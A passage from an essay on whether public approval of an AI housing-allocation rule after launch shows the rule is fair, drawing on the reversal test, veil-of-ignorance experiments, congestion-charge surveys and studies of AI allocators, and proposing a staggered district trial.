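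Still, rationalisation doesn't make every rule look equally good. On Cushman's account, the beliefs people invent should fit what they already know, so someone who recoils from a snake should conclude that it bites, not that it shoots crossbows. Residents would struggle to find a respectable reason for giving flats to officials' cousins, but they could easily find one for 0.3 or for 0.7. If their approval comes from rationalisation, the city can learn little from it about which of those two values is fairer.

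### Fairness as convention

Perhaps the rule has become fair since it took effect. Some of what we call fair depends on what people have agreed on or come to expect. Suppose Boris turned down a job in another town because the published weights told him he would get a flat within three years. The city would wrong him by changing the weights without warning, though it would not have wronged him by choosing different weights at the start. So a rule of 0.7 can gain a claim to fairness by its third year. The 40 per cent and 64 per cent figures could then both reflect sound judgment, because what residents were judging had changed.

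If fairness were only settled acceptance, the city could make any rule fair by keeping it until people stopped objecting, including 0.3 or a system that underrates applicants with patchy paperwork. Majority approval in the survey would make the rule fair rather than be evidence that it was. The minority who still objected would be wrong by definition, however good their arguments were. People who campaigned against widely accepted injustices would also have been wrong until most others came to agree with them.

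A more modest view is that convention settles the choice among rules that were acceptable to begin with. Driving on the right is an example, since driving on the left would work equally well if everyone did it. The choice between weights of 0.6 and 0.7 may be similar, and once people have planned their lives around one of them, the city has a good reason to keep it. But approval after deployment can't show that a rule was acceptable to begin with, so the city needs another argument for that.

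If the city had started at 0.3, people's expectations would also have been a reason to keep that weight. Such expectations are a reason to change a settled rule slowly and to compensate people like Boris, but they don't show that the city chose well. They also matter only for what residents know about and can plan around, which includes a published weight but not an unnoticed error in the AI system's estimates of need.

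### What a suspect origin takes away

If the city learns that exposure produced some of the approval, it should give that approval less weight, because the likelihood ratio moves towards 1. This is no reason to think the rule unfair. In the earlier calculation, the later majority raised the probability that the rule was fair from 0.27 to 0.30. If the city then discovers that residents would have come to approve of any rule, the later majority is no longer evidence of fairness, and the probability returns to 0.27 but doesn't fall below it. An opponent who cites the discovery as proof of unfairness commits the genetic fallacy.

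If the city won approval by hiding results, that can count against the rule. Officials have more motive to hide results that look bad, so concealment is some evidence of a bad rule. Deceiving residents also wrongs them, whatever the weight is. Approval that comes from habituation isn't evidence of a bad rule in the same way, because people can get used to a good rule as easily as to a bad one.

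## Tests of the reasons behind approval

Williams's principle discounts approval because of where it came from. The city could also use a reasons-based test, which checks whether people now approve of the rule because of considerations that support it or because it is in force. If they approve because of the supporting considerations, their approval should change when those considerations change, for instance when they learn that the system overlooks some of the neediest applicants. It should not change when only the rule's status does, for instance when an interviewer presents the weight of 0.7 as a proposal from somewhere else. If they approve because the rule is in force, their approval should change in the second case but not the first.

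Asking residents for their reasons isn't enough, because both supporters and critics are good at finding reasons for what they already think. Before Sweden's congestion charges began, opponents complained that a flat fee was unfair to poor motorists. Maria Börjesson, who studied attitudes to the charges, says in KTH's *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging* (2014) that this was "just something people say". Those who said it were mostly people who disliked taxes and the cost of driving, not people who worried about the poor. A useful test therefore has to change residents' reasons and check whether their approval changes too.

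### Moving the weight both ways

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) discusses proposals to raise human intelligence by genetic engineering. Many people think this would have bad consequences overall, and most of them presumably think that lowering intelligence would be bad too. This commits them to the view that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small move in either direction makes things worse. But when a quantity can take a wide range of values, very few of them are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the actual value were one. Bostrom and Ord conclude that people who reject both changes owe an explanation, and that if they can't give one, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

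For the housing list, an interviewer would ask Boris's sister whether a weight of 0.6 or 0.8 would be fairer than 0.7. If she rejected both, the interviewer would ask what makes 0.7 best. "People in shelters can't wait" is a reason to prefer 0.8, and "Boris has waited for years" is a reason to prefer 0.6. "It strikes a balance" is true of every weight between 0 and 1, so it can't be her reason for choosing 0.7.

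One good answer is that changing the rule would itself be disruptive. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the metric system, which the United States might be right not to adopt even though nearly everyone considers it superior. Changing the published weight would similarly disrupt the plans Boris has made around it. Risk is another possible answer, but only if the likely losses from a change outweigh the likely gains, since unexpected effects can also be good. A third is that some process selected the present value for its merits. We can assume that the ratio of heart size to body size is about right because evolution would have weeded out bad ratios. The housing weight has no such history, but residents favoured 0.7 on average before launch, without having lived under it, and anyone may cite that.

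The test can also be run as a survey question, with the answers compared against an expected share. Suppose, as in the earlier model, that residents' favourite weights before launch follow a bell curve around 0.7 with a variance of 0.04. Someone who judges weights by their distance from a favourite will reject both 0.6 and 0.8 only if that favourite lies between 0.65 and 0.75. About 20 per cent of residents have a favourite in that range. If half of residents reject both changes two years later, something has drawn them towards 0.7. The cause could be status quo bias, transition costs or real learning, so the interviewer still has to ask residents for their reasons.

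Bostrom and Ord argue by thought experiment and did not run the test on a sample of people. They cite a study of Californian electricity customers that shows what the test is meant to detect. One group of customers had much more reliable service than the other, and researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the high-reliability group, 60.2 per cent chose what they already had and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. In the low-reliability group, 58.3 per cent chose what they had and 5.8 per cent chose the better service. Some of this preference for the existing service may be sensible, since a household used to power cuts may have bought a generator, but generators are unlikely to explain all of it.

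Refusing to change a value isn't always suspicious. If a rule gives two equally needy districts the same number of flats, any change makes the division less equal, and Bostrom and Ord accept that equality can put a value at a local optimum. A weight of 0.5 isn't special in this way, because the balance it sets between need and waiting depends on how the city scaled them. Bostrom and Ord also note that the test is less decisive about large changes. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test's useful range is narrower than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they missed a way for defenders of the status quo to meet the burden of proof.

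### The double reversal

A resident can pass the simple test by citing transition costs, without saying anything about fairness. Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test addresses this with a scenario in which a poison in the water supply will lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent gene therapy can exactly offset it. Most people would use the therapy. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which would leave everyone cleverer than they were originally. If we should not then damage our brains to stay as we are, there is a strong case that the therapy would have been a good idea even without the poison.

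In the housing-list version, a new privacy law stops the city from using medical records, which halves the differences between applicants' need scores. Waiting time now has more influence on the ranking, so the old formula, which gives need a weight of 0.7, behaves as if that weight were 0.54. The city raises the official weight to 0.82 to keep housing roughly the same people. Some years later the law changes back and the need scores spread out again. If the city leaves the formula unchanged, need will have an effective weight of 0.82. Should the city go back to 0.7?

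People can use "the status quo" to mean either how flats are currently divided or what happens if nobody intervenes, and the story separates the two. A resident who wants both corrections has been consistent. One who wanted the first but wouldn't bother with the second has favoured the status quo both times, in a different sense each time, and never had a reason to prefer 0.7 to 0.82.

The city needs more than consistency, though, because someone who has simply grown used to seeing flats go to people like Ana at the present rate would also want both corrections. The double reversal is therefore poor at exposing an attachment to the familiar division, though it is good at exposing a dislike of change. Bostrom and Ord briefly consider whether people in their story might accept the enhancement because they had got used to the therapy, and dismiss this as unlikely to matter in realistic cases.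 They may be right about gene therapy, but with the housing list, the city is trying to detect whether people have got used to the present division, so it can't assume the effect is small.

### Choosing without knowing one's place

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they will occupy in society. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, turned this into an experiment about an AI allocator, with 2,508 participants across five online studies. Each participant harvested trees in a group with three computer bots, which most participants took for people. Some positions in the group were far more productive than others. The participant chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow, which was either to help the worst-off members or to collect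 as many trees as possible by helping those who were already doing well. Some participants knew their own position when they chose, and others did not.

| Study | People recruited | What was different | Effect of the veil on the odds of choosing to help the worst-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 times |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with an avatar | 2.2 times |
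| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 times |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

If half of the people who knew their position had chosen to help the worst-off, odds 2.6 times as high would mean that 72 per cent of those behind the veil did so. The first study's estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 2.7 to 37.6.

After the game, the researchers moved people to new positions at random and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. They were most interested in people whose principle had helped them in the first round but would now leave them out. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept that principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. This is roughly what a reasons-based test should do. Those who had known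 their position knew from the start that the principle would benefit them, and most dropped it when it no longer did. People were no more likely to keep the other principle if they had chosen it behind the veil; 29 per cent of them kept it, compared with 33 per cent of those who had known their position.

Weidinger and colleagues call this result reflective endorsement, but their test is less strict than the definition used here. Participants considered the principle's effects and one alternative, but nobody asked them to consider how they had come to approve of the principle.

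The researchers think the veil works by making people reason about fairness. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5 per cent for attitudes to risk and 2.5 per cent for liberal or conservative views. But people gave these explanations after choosing, so some may be rationalisations. If people help the worst-off out of fairness to others, the preference should also weaken a great deal when the others are bots, but in the fourth study it didn't clearly do so. The fifth study removed the descriptions of the principles but kept the bar charts of who would get what, and its result suggests that the wording matters. With 235 participants, however, it could easily have missed an effect of the size found in the second and third studies. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists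 demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers said that harvesting was a very specific setting and that the results might vary across regions and cultures.

The city could run something similar by having residents choose between 0.7 and 0.3 before drawing lots for whether they will be Ana, Boris or somebody else on the list. That would expose people who approve because they got a flat, but it would do very little about habituation. Boris's sister has no stake in the list, and if two years of hearing about it have made 0.7 feel normal to her, it will still feel normal behind the veil. Rawls imagined people who didn't know the particular circumstances of their society or their own place in it, but nobody can make residents forget which rule they have been living under.

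### Telling people what they didn't know

If approval depends on people not having heard about the rule's faults, telling them about those faults should lower their approval. China's social credit systems, which reward and punish people according to assessments of their "trustworthiness", provide a test. By 2018, 43 city governments had introduced pilots. The systems resemble an allocator because a bad record can restrict access to trains, good schools, government jobs and loans, though most made little use of advanced algorithms. Surveys found that almost 80 per cent of citizens supported them.

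Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) surveyed 750 students in three regions in 2019 for *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*. They randomly assigned the students to read about the social credit system punishing an offence such as drunk driving, punishing a citizen who had criticised the government, both, or neither. According to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, average support was 7.5 out of 10, and learning about the repressive uses lowered it by 12 per cent, or about 0.9 points. Reading about the punishment of offences such as drunk driving did not raise support. Support fell further among students who got their information only from state media, which fits that media's coverage. Only 2.8 per cent of 646 state media reports were negative about the system, and a single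 sentence in one report touched on possible political repression.

So some of the support depended on what people didn't know, but most of it lasted at least the few minutes until the students answered. The true drop may have been larger, because students who had just read that the system punishes critics had a new reason not to criticise it in a survey.

The direction of a change in opinion is harder to interpret than this example suggests. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 716 Americans about a company whose hiring algorithm gave Black applicants lower scores than similarly qualified White ones. Half of the participants first read two paragraphs about past and present racial discrimination in hiring. On average, this made no difference to how fair they thought the algorithm was. But the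 average combined two opposite shifts in opinion, shown here for the fairness of the algorithm's outcomes on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Participants | Without the history | With the history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | −1.32 | −1.59 |
| All other groups | −1.56 | −1.17 |

Everyone still considered the algorithm unfair, but after reading about discrimination, members of the groups that Lima and colleagues classed as disadvantaged objected to it less, and White participants objected more. The researchers suggest that a reminder of human prejudice may have made an algorithm look objective by comparison. If so, the first group responded reasonably, because they were comparing a biased program with biased recruiters and had learned more about the recruiters. Approval of the housing list could rise for the same reason if the city published evidence that clerks used to favour their friends, even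 if the formula stayed the same.

In the same experiment, some participants read that the algorithm learns from past human decisions, and others also read that it can therefore repeat human biases. These explanations increased people's belief that algorithms perpetuate bias but had almost no effect on perceived fairness, except that White participants who read the fuller version became somewhat more critical. If a city sees no reaction to its explanatory leaflet, it can't tell from that whether residents had already taken the facts into account, considered them irrelevant or skimmed the leaflet.

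Researchers can make a test of the reasons behind approval less ambiguous by choosing information that ought to matter on any view of fairness and saying in advance which way approval should move. For example, people who say they like the rule because it puts need first should approve of it less after learning that the system gives low need scores to people with incomplete paperwork. If their approval doesn't change, it probably wasn't based on need.

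### Arguing about it

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling partly to find out what people would think if they had to consider an issue properly. Pollsters survey a random sample of the public and give them briefing material that people on different sides have checked. The participants then discuss the issue in small moderated groups and question experts, so unlike people who only read a leaflet, they can get answers and may have to defend their opinions. Afterwards, they answer the original survey again. A similar sample that doesn't deliberate can serve as a comparison.

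A discussion of the housing list would be useful because it might seat Ana and Boris at the same table. Boris would have to explain to Ana, who sleeps in a shelter, why his years in the queue should count for more, and she would have to explain why her situation should. People who approved of the list only because they had never thought about it might change their minds. So might people who approved out of resignation, since someone who has given up on council meetings could speak more freely when the organisers actually want an answer. If approval fell from 64 to 50 per cent while the comparison sample stayed at 64, the city would learn that a fair part of the original approval had depended on people not having argued about the list. If it stayed at 64, that would be some evidence of reflective endorsement, provided that the discussion had covered rival weights and how the approval arose.

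Much depends on what the organisers give people to think with. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) tested one kind of guidance in *Utility on the brain*, a laboratory experiment without group discussion. Participants played the part of an employment agency that uses a model to allocate places on a job-coaching programme, and had to say which measure of fairness suited the case. The choice mattered because the same allocations looked very different under different measures:

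| Measure | White job seekers | Black job seekers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct predictions | 77% | 72% |
| Got a place | 88% | 67% |
| Got a place, among those whom coaching would help into work | 78% | 69% |
| Got a place and found work, among all job seekers | 69% | 46% |

The gap is 5 points on the first measure and 23 on the last. Some participants also received an ethical framework with instructions to consider how much each group gained or lost and what could make someone deserve a place. The framework included cost-effectiveness as one possible justification for inequality. These participants chose different measures from those without this guidance.

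Kandul and colleagues regard the guided choices as better informed, and perhaps they are, but the change in people's choices doesn't show this by itself. A framework that emphasised the value of waiting one's turn would presumably have changed people's choices too, in some other direction. Organisers of a deliberative poll face the same problem when they decide which considerations to put in the briefing, and a housing department that writes its own briefing will be tempted to include the ones that favour 0.7.

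### An unfamiliar case

Residents who approve of the housing rule because they think need should usually come before waiting ought to apply similar reasoning to other goods. The city can therefore ask them about a case where there is no rule to get used to. Suppose a clinic has one place for a new treatment. One patient is in severe pain and joined the list last month, while another is in moderate pain and has waited for years. If residents who defend 0.7 in housing on grounds of need give the place to the second patient, that principle probably explains little of their approval.

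The ferry question that Hamilton and colleagues asked residents of Stockholm and Helsinki is close to a transfer test of this sort. Support for a congestion charge was much higher in Stockholm, which already had one, than in Helsinki, but support for allocating ferry places by price was only slightly higher. This is a reason to think the extra support came from having the charge in place, which is how Börjesson and colleagues explained the rise in support in Gothenburg.

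A resident who judges two cases differently isn't necessarily being inconsistent, because people may sensibly hold that different goods call for different principles. A driver who can't afford a road charge can take the bus, but a passenger who can't afford the ferry may be stuck on an island. The interviewer should therefore ask residents what makes the two cases different, and then present a third case that has that feature. For example, a resident who says that waiting matters in medicine because illness gets worse with time should give waiting less credit where the condition is stable. If the resident needs a new exception for every case, there isn't much of a principle behind their answers.

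### When the rule supplies the reasons

All of these tests depend on good reasons being good evidence, but living under the rule may change which reasons people find convincing. After two years under a weight of 0.7, residents have heard many stories about families leaving shelters, and may now see years in a queue as luck. Under 0.3, they would have heard about patient people who finally got a home, and might now see "need" as a reward for knowing how to fill in forms. Residents of either city could defend their own weight fluently and sincerely.

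Evidence from Sweden hints that this happens. According to KTH, arguments against taxation, including the complaint about poor motorists, all but disappeared once the congestion charges took effect, while environmental arguments continued to help the charges gain acceptance. Perhaps the charges changed which arguments seemed to matter. But Börjesson also says that the change of opinion had no connection with any of the arguments for or against. In that case, the arguments may never have been the reasons for people's opinions, and opponents may have dropped them when they lost. In the housing city, a test could challenge the arguments people give for approving of the allocator. If those arguments aren't their real reasons, the test should reveal approval that doesn't depend on them. If exposure has really changed what people find convincing, their approval will withstand the challenge.

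Deliberation is weakened most, because it relies on how people weigh reasons against each other, and the allocator has changed that. The participants have also all lived under the same rule, so they are likely to find the same arguments persuasive and to take their agreement as confirmation. Transfer is weakened nearly as much. Residents who learned from the housing list that need comes first will apply the same principle to the clinic, and their consistency shows that they hold it but not where they got it.

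The reversal test weakens as well. In the earlier model, exposure moves each resident's favourite 60 per cent of the way to the rule in force, which raises the share whose favourite lies between 0.65 and 0.75 from 20 to 47 per cent. If their reasons moved too, all of them can explain why both 0.6 and 0.8 would be worse. The veil loses little, but only because it never tested for habit. The information test holds up best, at least where approval depends on a mistake. A resident who believes that the system catches every family in a shelter is wrong however much weight they give to need, and finding out will probably matter to them.

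Combining several tests helps less if exposure can change people's reasons as well as their approval. Suppose approval that rests on independent reasons passes each of four tests with probability 0.9, and approval that comes from exposure passes each with probability 0.5. If the results are otherwise unrelated, passing all four favours independent reasons by about 10.5 to 1. Now suppose that in 30 per cent of the cases where approval comes from exposure, exposure has also reshaped the reasons, so that the approval passes as often as approval based on independent reasons. Passing all four then favours independent reasons by only about 2.7 to 1. Adding more tests of the same kind cannot raise the ratio above about 3.3 to 1, because the reshaped 30 per cent will pass those just as often too.

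One way to get past that limit is to present the residents' reasons for 0.7 to people in a city that has lived under 0.3, and see whether the reasons persuade anybody there. Those people have been exposed to the opposite influence, so if the shelter figures still move them towards 0.7, familiarity with 0.7 can't be the explanation. Suppose independent reasons pass this test with probability 0.6, and reasons that depend on exposure, reshaped or not, pass it with probability 0.2. One success then raises the ratio from 2.7 to 1 to about 8 to 1, which is far more than any number of extra tests at home could achieve.

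Residents of each city have to hear the other city's arguments. Residents under 0.3 will have their own arguments about how people are affected by waiting for years while others overtake them, and those arguments might persuade some residents under 0.7. If each city's reasons convince only its own residents, the city with 0.7 should stop citing the quality of its residents' arguments as evidence for its weight, because the other city could say the same about 0.3.

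## What studies of AI allocators have measured

Swedish drivers and Zurich students are only stand-ins for people who live under an AI allocator. Researchers have also asked people about such allocators directly, often to design one. Three of these projects date from 2019 to 2022, so their AI methods are outdated, but the city allocating housing could still copy how they collected opinions. It should first find out whose opinions they collected, what those people had experienced, and whether any answer could have counted against the allocation rule.

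### Opinions collected to build a rule

412 Food Rescue is a nonprofit whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations that can use it. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe the year they spent helping its donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff design the algorithm that matches donations to recipients. Each participant built a model of their own views on how to balance equity against efficiency. For each donation, the models rank the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings by adding up points, with more points for a higher place. The staff then see the recommendations, with explanations.

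Participants trusted the finished algorithm and considered it fair. They had spent a year designing it rather than receiving food under it, so habituation to its decisions can't explain their approval. But people often think well of things they helped make. Having had a say is a decent reason to call a procedure fair, though it would apply equally to any other formula the group had settled on. Another test, which the algorithm could have failed, didn't depend on anyone's approval. On historic data, the algorithm distributed donations more equitably than human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency.

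Kidney exchanges swap donors among patients whose own willing donors are incompatible with them. Freedman and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's moral preferences to break ties between possible matches. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, describe the general method, in which people choose between pairs of options and researchers estimate from those choices how much weight people give each feature. These opinions are collected before the rule exists, so the rule can't have shaped them. But almost any answers would have produced some set of weights, so the answers can't show that the resulting rule is fair.

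*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) analysed 80 papers that call their approach participatory, and found that most consult people about particular settings but leave the key design decisions to others. A survey about the weight w is this kind of consultation, and it gives residents no way to object to ranking people by a score at all.

### A vote after playing under both rules

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), people voted on rules they had experienced. Groups of four played an investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received a smaller or equal amount. Players could put coins into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule divided it among them.

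Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and three poor players each put in both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three standard rules would divide it as follows.

| Rule | Basis for dividing the fund | Rich player | Each poor player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

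The researchers trained neural networks to imitate earlier players, then had an AI system search for the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. The rule it found resembles the liberal egalitarian one but returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of their coins. New players tried this rule for 10 rounds and a rival for 10 rounds, then voted on which to play again. One of the rivals was a "rational" rule, which the researchers had trained on simulated players who simply maximised their own earnings. The AI's share of the votes was:

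| Coins received by each player | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against "rational" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% | 55% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% | 51% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% | 67% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% | 64% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 71% | 60% | 65% | 48% |

The vote could go against the AI's rule, and it did in two of the twenty comparisons. Neither defeat is conclusive, because four people who have played together don't vote independently. Overall, the rule won a majority against every rival, though only 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one.

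As when half the volunteers practised with 0.7 and half with 0.3, equal experience stops familiarity from favouring either rule. Let m be the approval a rule would get without any help from familiarity, and f the approval that familiarity adds. Rule A's lead over rule B is then

(m_A + f_A) − (m_B + f_B),

which reduces to m_A − m_B if familiarity adds the same amount to both. People may also favour the rule they played last, so the researchers varied the order between groups. None of this helps if playing under both changes what people want from any rule, and one of two bad rules will still win a vote.

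Participants saw slightly more of the strict egalitarian rule than of the other rules. Everyone began with 10 rounds of equal shares, and even under other rules the screen showed what equal shares would have paid, labelled as the "original" earnings. If familiarity wins votes, this rule had an advantage, yet it lost by the widest margin, which is good evidence that familiarity did not produce the AI's victory over it. However, the extra rounds may also have put people off, because contributions decline under equal shares as players learn to rely on others' contributions.

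Players' votes reflected their payouts more than their views on fairness. A player's payout relative to their starting coins was the only measured factor that predicted votes between the AI's rule and each of its four rivals. Of the answers players gave after voting, those about which rule would be better for them personally were by far the best predictor. Their answers about which rule was fairer also predicted their votes, but people may call a rule fair because they have just voted for it. Players rated the AI's rule as more transparent or predictable than equal shares, which is odd because hardly any rule is easier to predict than equal shares.

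The simulated voters used in training compared only relative payouts, using a fixed formula. The AI system could therefore win votes by changing what people earned, but not by changing what they considered fair. An allocator trained for years on real residents' approval could do both. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the use of similar methods to design auctions and tax policies. A tax policy may last for decades, so a vote after ten rounds would be a poor guide to what people will think of it.

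### Winners, losers and people with no stake

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, measured how much receiving a favourable decision affects people's fairness ratings. They told workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, that an algorithm had judged whether they deserved a qualification that gives access to better-paid work. The researchers actually assigned passes and fails at random. They also showed some workers similar error rates for all groups, and others very unequal rates, such as 2.6 per cent for men and 10.7 per cent for women.

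Among the 579 people in the analysis, failing lowered the fairness rating by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, while unequal error rates lowered it by 0.41. This preference for a process that gave us a good result is called outcome favourability. It differs from habituation because it needs no time to develop, and from learning because a random result contains no information about the algorithm.

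The housing city's survey could mislead because its results depend on who answers. If 10 per cent of respondents have received a flat in one survey and 40 per cent in the next, Wang and colleagues' estimate implies that the average rating would rise by about 0.31 points, three quarters as large as the drop caused by unequal error rates. The number of flats is the same under any weight, so outcome favourability gives neither a weight of 0.7 nor one of 0.3 a general advantage. But approval will rise if the city builds more flats, or if grateful tenants are more willing to fill in questionnaires than people still on the waiting list.

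Estornell, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, ran a similar experiment with 1,404 workers, whom they hired or rejected at random for a task labelling pictures of dogs. Hired workers were again more positive, but in some cases workers' opinions depended more on whether they were at a disadvantage on a characteristic the algorithm supposedly used than on whether they were hired. Hired workers were largely indifferent to which of three algorithms had chosen them, while rejected workers had preferences, at least when they knew how accurate each algorithm was. If housing works the same way, people who got flats will raise the approval figure without helping the city choose between weights, and the city will learn more from people who didn't get one.

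Researchers can avoid the problem by asking people with nothing to gain. *Balancing Act* (Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues, 2024) asked 480 people to rate ways of ranking students for a school district's fictional scholarships. Respondents strongly preferred rankings that followed grades. They had received no money under any of the rules that could have influenced their opinions, but they also had no experience of waiting for a scholarship under one.

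*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. Its 85 respondents, recruited largely through a university and data-science groups, answered a single survey between November 2023 and January 2024. They rated hypothetical models for detecting cancer in two racial groups. When shown that separate models for each group were equally accurate, or when shown no figures, respondents preferred a combined model that was equally accurate for both groups. When shown that the separate models differed in accuracy, they tended to judge a combined model that preserved the difference as fairer. They may have reasonably inferred that cancer was harder to detect in one group. Even so, the result points to a risk for the city's questionnaire, because describing how the list currently divides flats could change what people call fair before they reach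 the first question.

The evidence also comes mostly from the United States, where 23 of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed in 2021 took place. The most common subject was criminal justice, with 11 studies.

### Asking the same person again

All these surveys assume that people would give the same answer next week. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients sometimes on opposite sides and their characteristics in a different order. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

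Participants almost never changed their answer about a pair of patients when nearly everyone agreed on it. On the three controversial pairs in the larger study, about 13 per cent of answers went against the person's own usual choice, although nothing relevant had changed. Only five of the 52 participants were consistent on all six pairs. People took longer over the unusual answers, and wavered more when their other choices implied that the two patients had similar claims, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason.

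If residents waver this much about the housing rule, up to 23 per cent of them would answer differently in two surveys a week apart. A city that counted changed minds after an information leaflet could easily mistake this for an effect of the leaflet. Random wavering doesn't explain the rise from 40 to 64 per cent, however. It pulls approval towards 50 per cent in both surveys, so the shares of residents whose usual answer is "fair" would really be about 36 and 69 per cent. That makes the true rise larger than the measured one. (Boerstler and colleagues studied individuals and did not test whether the group's overall judgment was stable.)

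The participants' models in WeBuildAI could preserve opinions from before launch. In two years' time, researchers could run Boris's model on cases nobody had thought of at launch and compare its answers with those of a new model of him. But in the larger kidney study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on only about 80 per cent of all possible pairs. The figure was about 89 per cent for an imaginary participant who applied one rule perfectly, so roughly half of the disagreement came from the modelling. If Boris's two models differed on about a fifth of cases, that would not be evidence that the rule had changed his opinions.

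### A test that the housing rule could fail

None of these experiments followed people from before an allocator launched through years of living under it. WeBuildAI's participants judged an algorithm they had designed, Koster and colleagues' players voted after 20 or 30 rounds of experience, and the other participants judged one decision or a description. A city that has not yet launched its housing system could collect the missing evidence by combining these experiments' methods with the earlier ones.

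1. A year before launch, and again in the last week, the city surveys the same 3,000 residents across 12 districts. It interviews 300 of them a second time a few days later, to measure wavering, and deposits the dated answers with an outside body.
2. It draws lots. Four districts use a weight of 0.7 for two years and then 0.3, four use 0.3 and then 0.7, and four keep the clerks' old list throughout. Each district has its own flats.
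3. After four years, it asks everyone about both weights and reports the answers separately for people who got a flat, people who applied without success, and people who never applied.
4. Before answering, a random half read a report on the system's results and mistakes, which supporters and opponents have both checked. Interviewers also put the reversal test to people who favour 0.7, and present their reasons to residents of the four districts that kept the old list.

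The held-back districts are the comparison group for the difference-in-differences analysis. The other eight districts show which of the two weights people prefer once they know both. They can't show whether a weighted sum of need and waiting time is a fair way to rank people, because everyone there has lived with rankings based on such a sum for four years.

The city also has to publish, before launch, which results would count against 0.7. It could say that the weight fails if its lead over 0.3 in the eight districts is below 10 points, or if the lead disappears among unsuccessful applicants or among people who read the report. In any of these cases, the city would stop claiming that residents had endorsed the weight and would reopen the choice. It should also set the wording of the questions and the date of the final survey in advance, so that nobody can delay the survey until opinion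 is more favorable.

A threshold below 10 points would be hard to defend. If the lead typically varies by 10 points between districts, the average over eight districts is uncertain by about 8 points in either direction.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fair rule would pass all three conditions with probability 0.6 and an unfair one with probability 0.15. If the odds that a rule is fair started even, passing would raise them to 4 to 1. The survey after habituation raised them to only 1.125 to 1, so this test is much more severe. But a fair rule would fail four times in ten, and officials would have to accept that risk before they saw any results.

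### Who bears the cost

The surveys would be the easiest part. Dividing the flats between districts makes the system less efficient, because a family may wait in one district while a suitable flat stands empty in the next. Staff would have to run three sets of rules for four years, and the council would have to leave all three unchanged even after an election.

The draw does more harm to applicants. Ana gets the flat if her district starts with 0.7, but if it starts with 0.3, Boris gets it and she stays in the shelter because of a draw she had no say in. The city could reply that there are too few flats for everyone under any rule, and that drawing lots at least favours no district. It might add that medical researchers also assign treatments at random when experts are unsure which is better.

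The medical comparison is weaker than it looks, because patients in a trial don't know which treatment will help them, whereas Ana knows that 0.7 would help her and 0.3 would not. The city is unsure whether she ought to come first. She could fairly complain that she is sleeping in a shelter so that officials can find out what other people think of it. Her complaint is stronger if most residents favoured 0.7 before launch, since the city would then be imposing a weight it has reason to think people reject. Holding districts back raises a similar problem if the clerks' list turns out to be clearly worse.

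Some safeguards would reduce the harm. The city could house the most urgent applicants first in every district and vary the weight only for the rest. It could correct any error in the need scores everywhere, including the one that affects people with incomplete paperwork, and agree in advance to stop the trial if more people sleep in shelters. It could also compare a weight of 0.7 with 0.6 instead of with 0.3. But each of these safeguards makes the trial less informative. Residents may hardly notice the difference between 0.6 and 0.7, and if applicants like Ana are always housed first, the city learns little about whether they should be.

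If the city decides it can't justify varying the weight, it can still keep the dated baseline, the repeat interviews, the separate results for unsuccessful applicants, the report and the published conditions for failure. To give people equal experience of the 0.3 weight, it would have to rely on volunteers who practise with both weights on anonymous case files. The volunteers would learn less than people who had lived under both weights, but nobody would wait longer for a flat because of the experiment.
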